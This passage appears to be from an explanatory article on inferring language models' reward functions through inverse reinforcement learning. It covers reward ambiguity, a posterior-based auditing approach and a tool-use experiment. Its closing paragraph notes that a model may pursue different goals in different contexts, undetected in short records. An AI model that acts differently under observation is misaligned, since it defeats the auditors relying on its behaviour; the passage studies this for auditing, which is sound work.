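Researchers who have begun applying inverse reinforcement learning to language models face the same ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (2025) points out that the rewards implicit in models trained on human feedback can't be uniquely reconstructed, just as in the classical problem. It therefore gives special attention to failures, which further constrain the reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) instead computes a posterior over a model's possible reward functions, tracks how it narrows as evidence is added, and then fine-tunes a model with the inferred reward to test that reward.

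Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also tried their method on a small language model that had to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The researchers measured how often the trained model rated the correct answer above one with at most one wrong tool call. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, and a constant reward would score 50%.

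Reproducing a short record of an AI system's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an inferred reward captures the system's goals. The reward can still fail in a new setting, as c = 5 did. It is better to check how much the compatible rewards' predictions differ in the setting that matters, and to observe the system in conditions where they differ most. This is easier with a language model than with a person, because a researcher can run the same model repeatedly from the same starting point and change one condition at a time.

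Combining records from different conditions assumes that the agent has the same weights in all of them. A person may care more about effort in a laboratory than at home, and a model may optimize for different goals in different contexts. Such a difference may go undetected when both records are very short, just as a change of priorities may go undetected within a short window.
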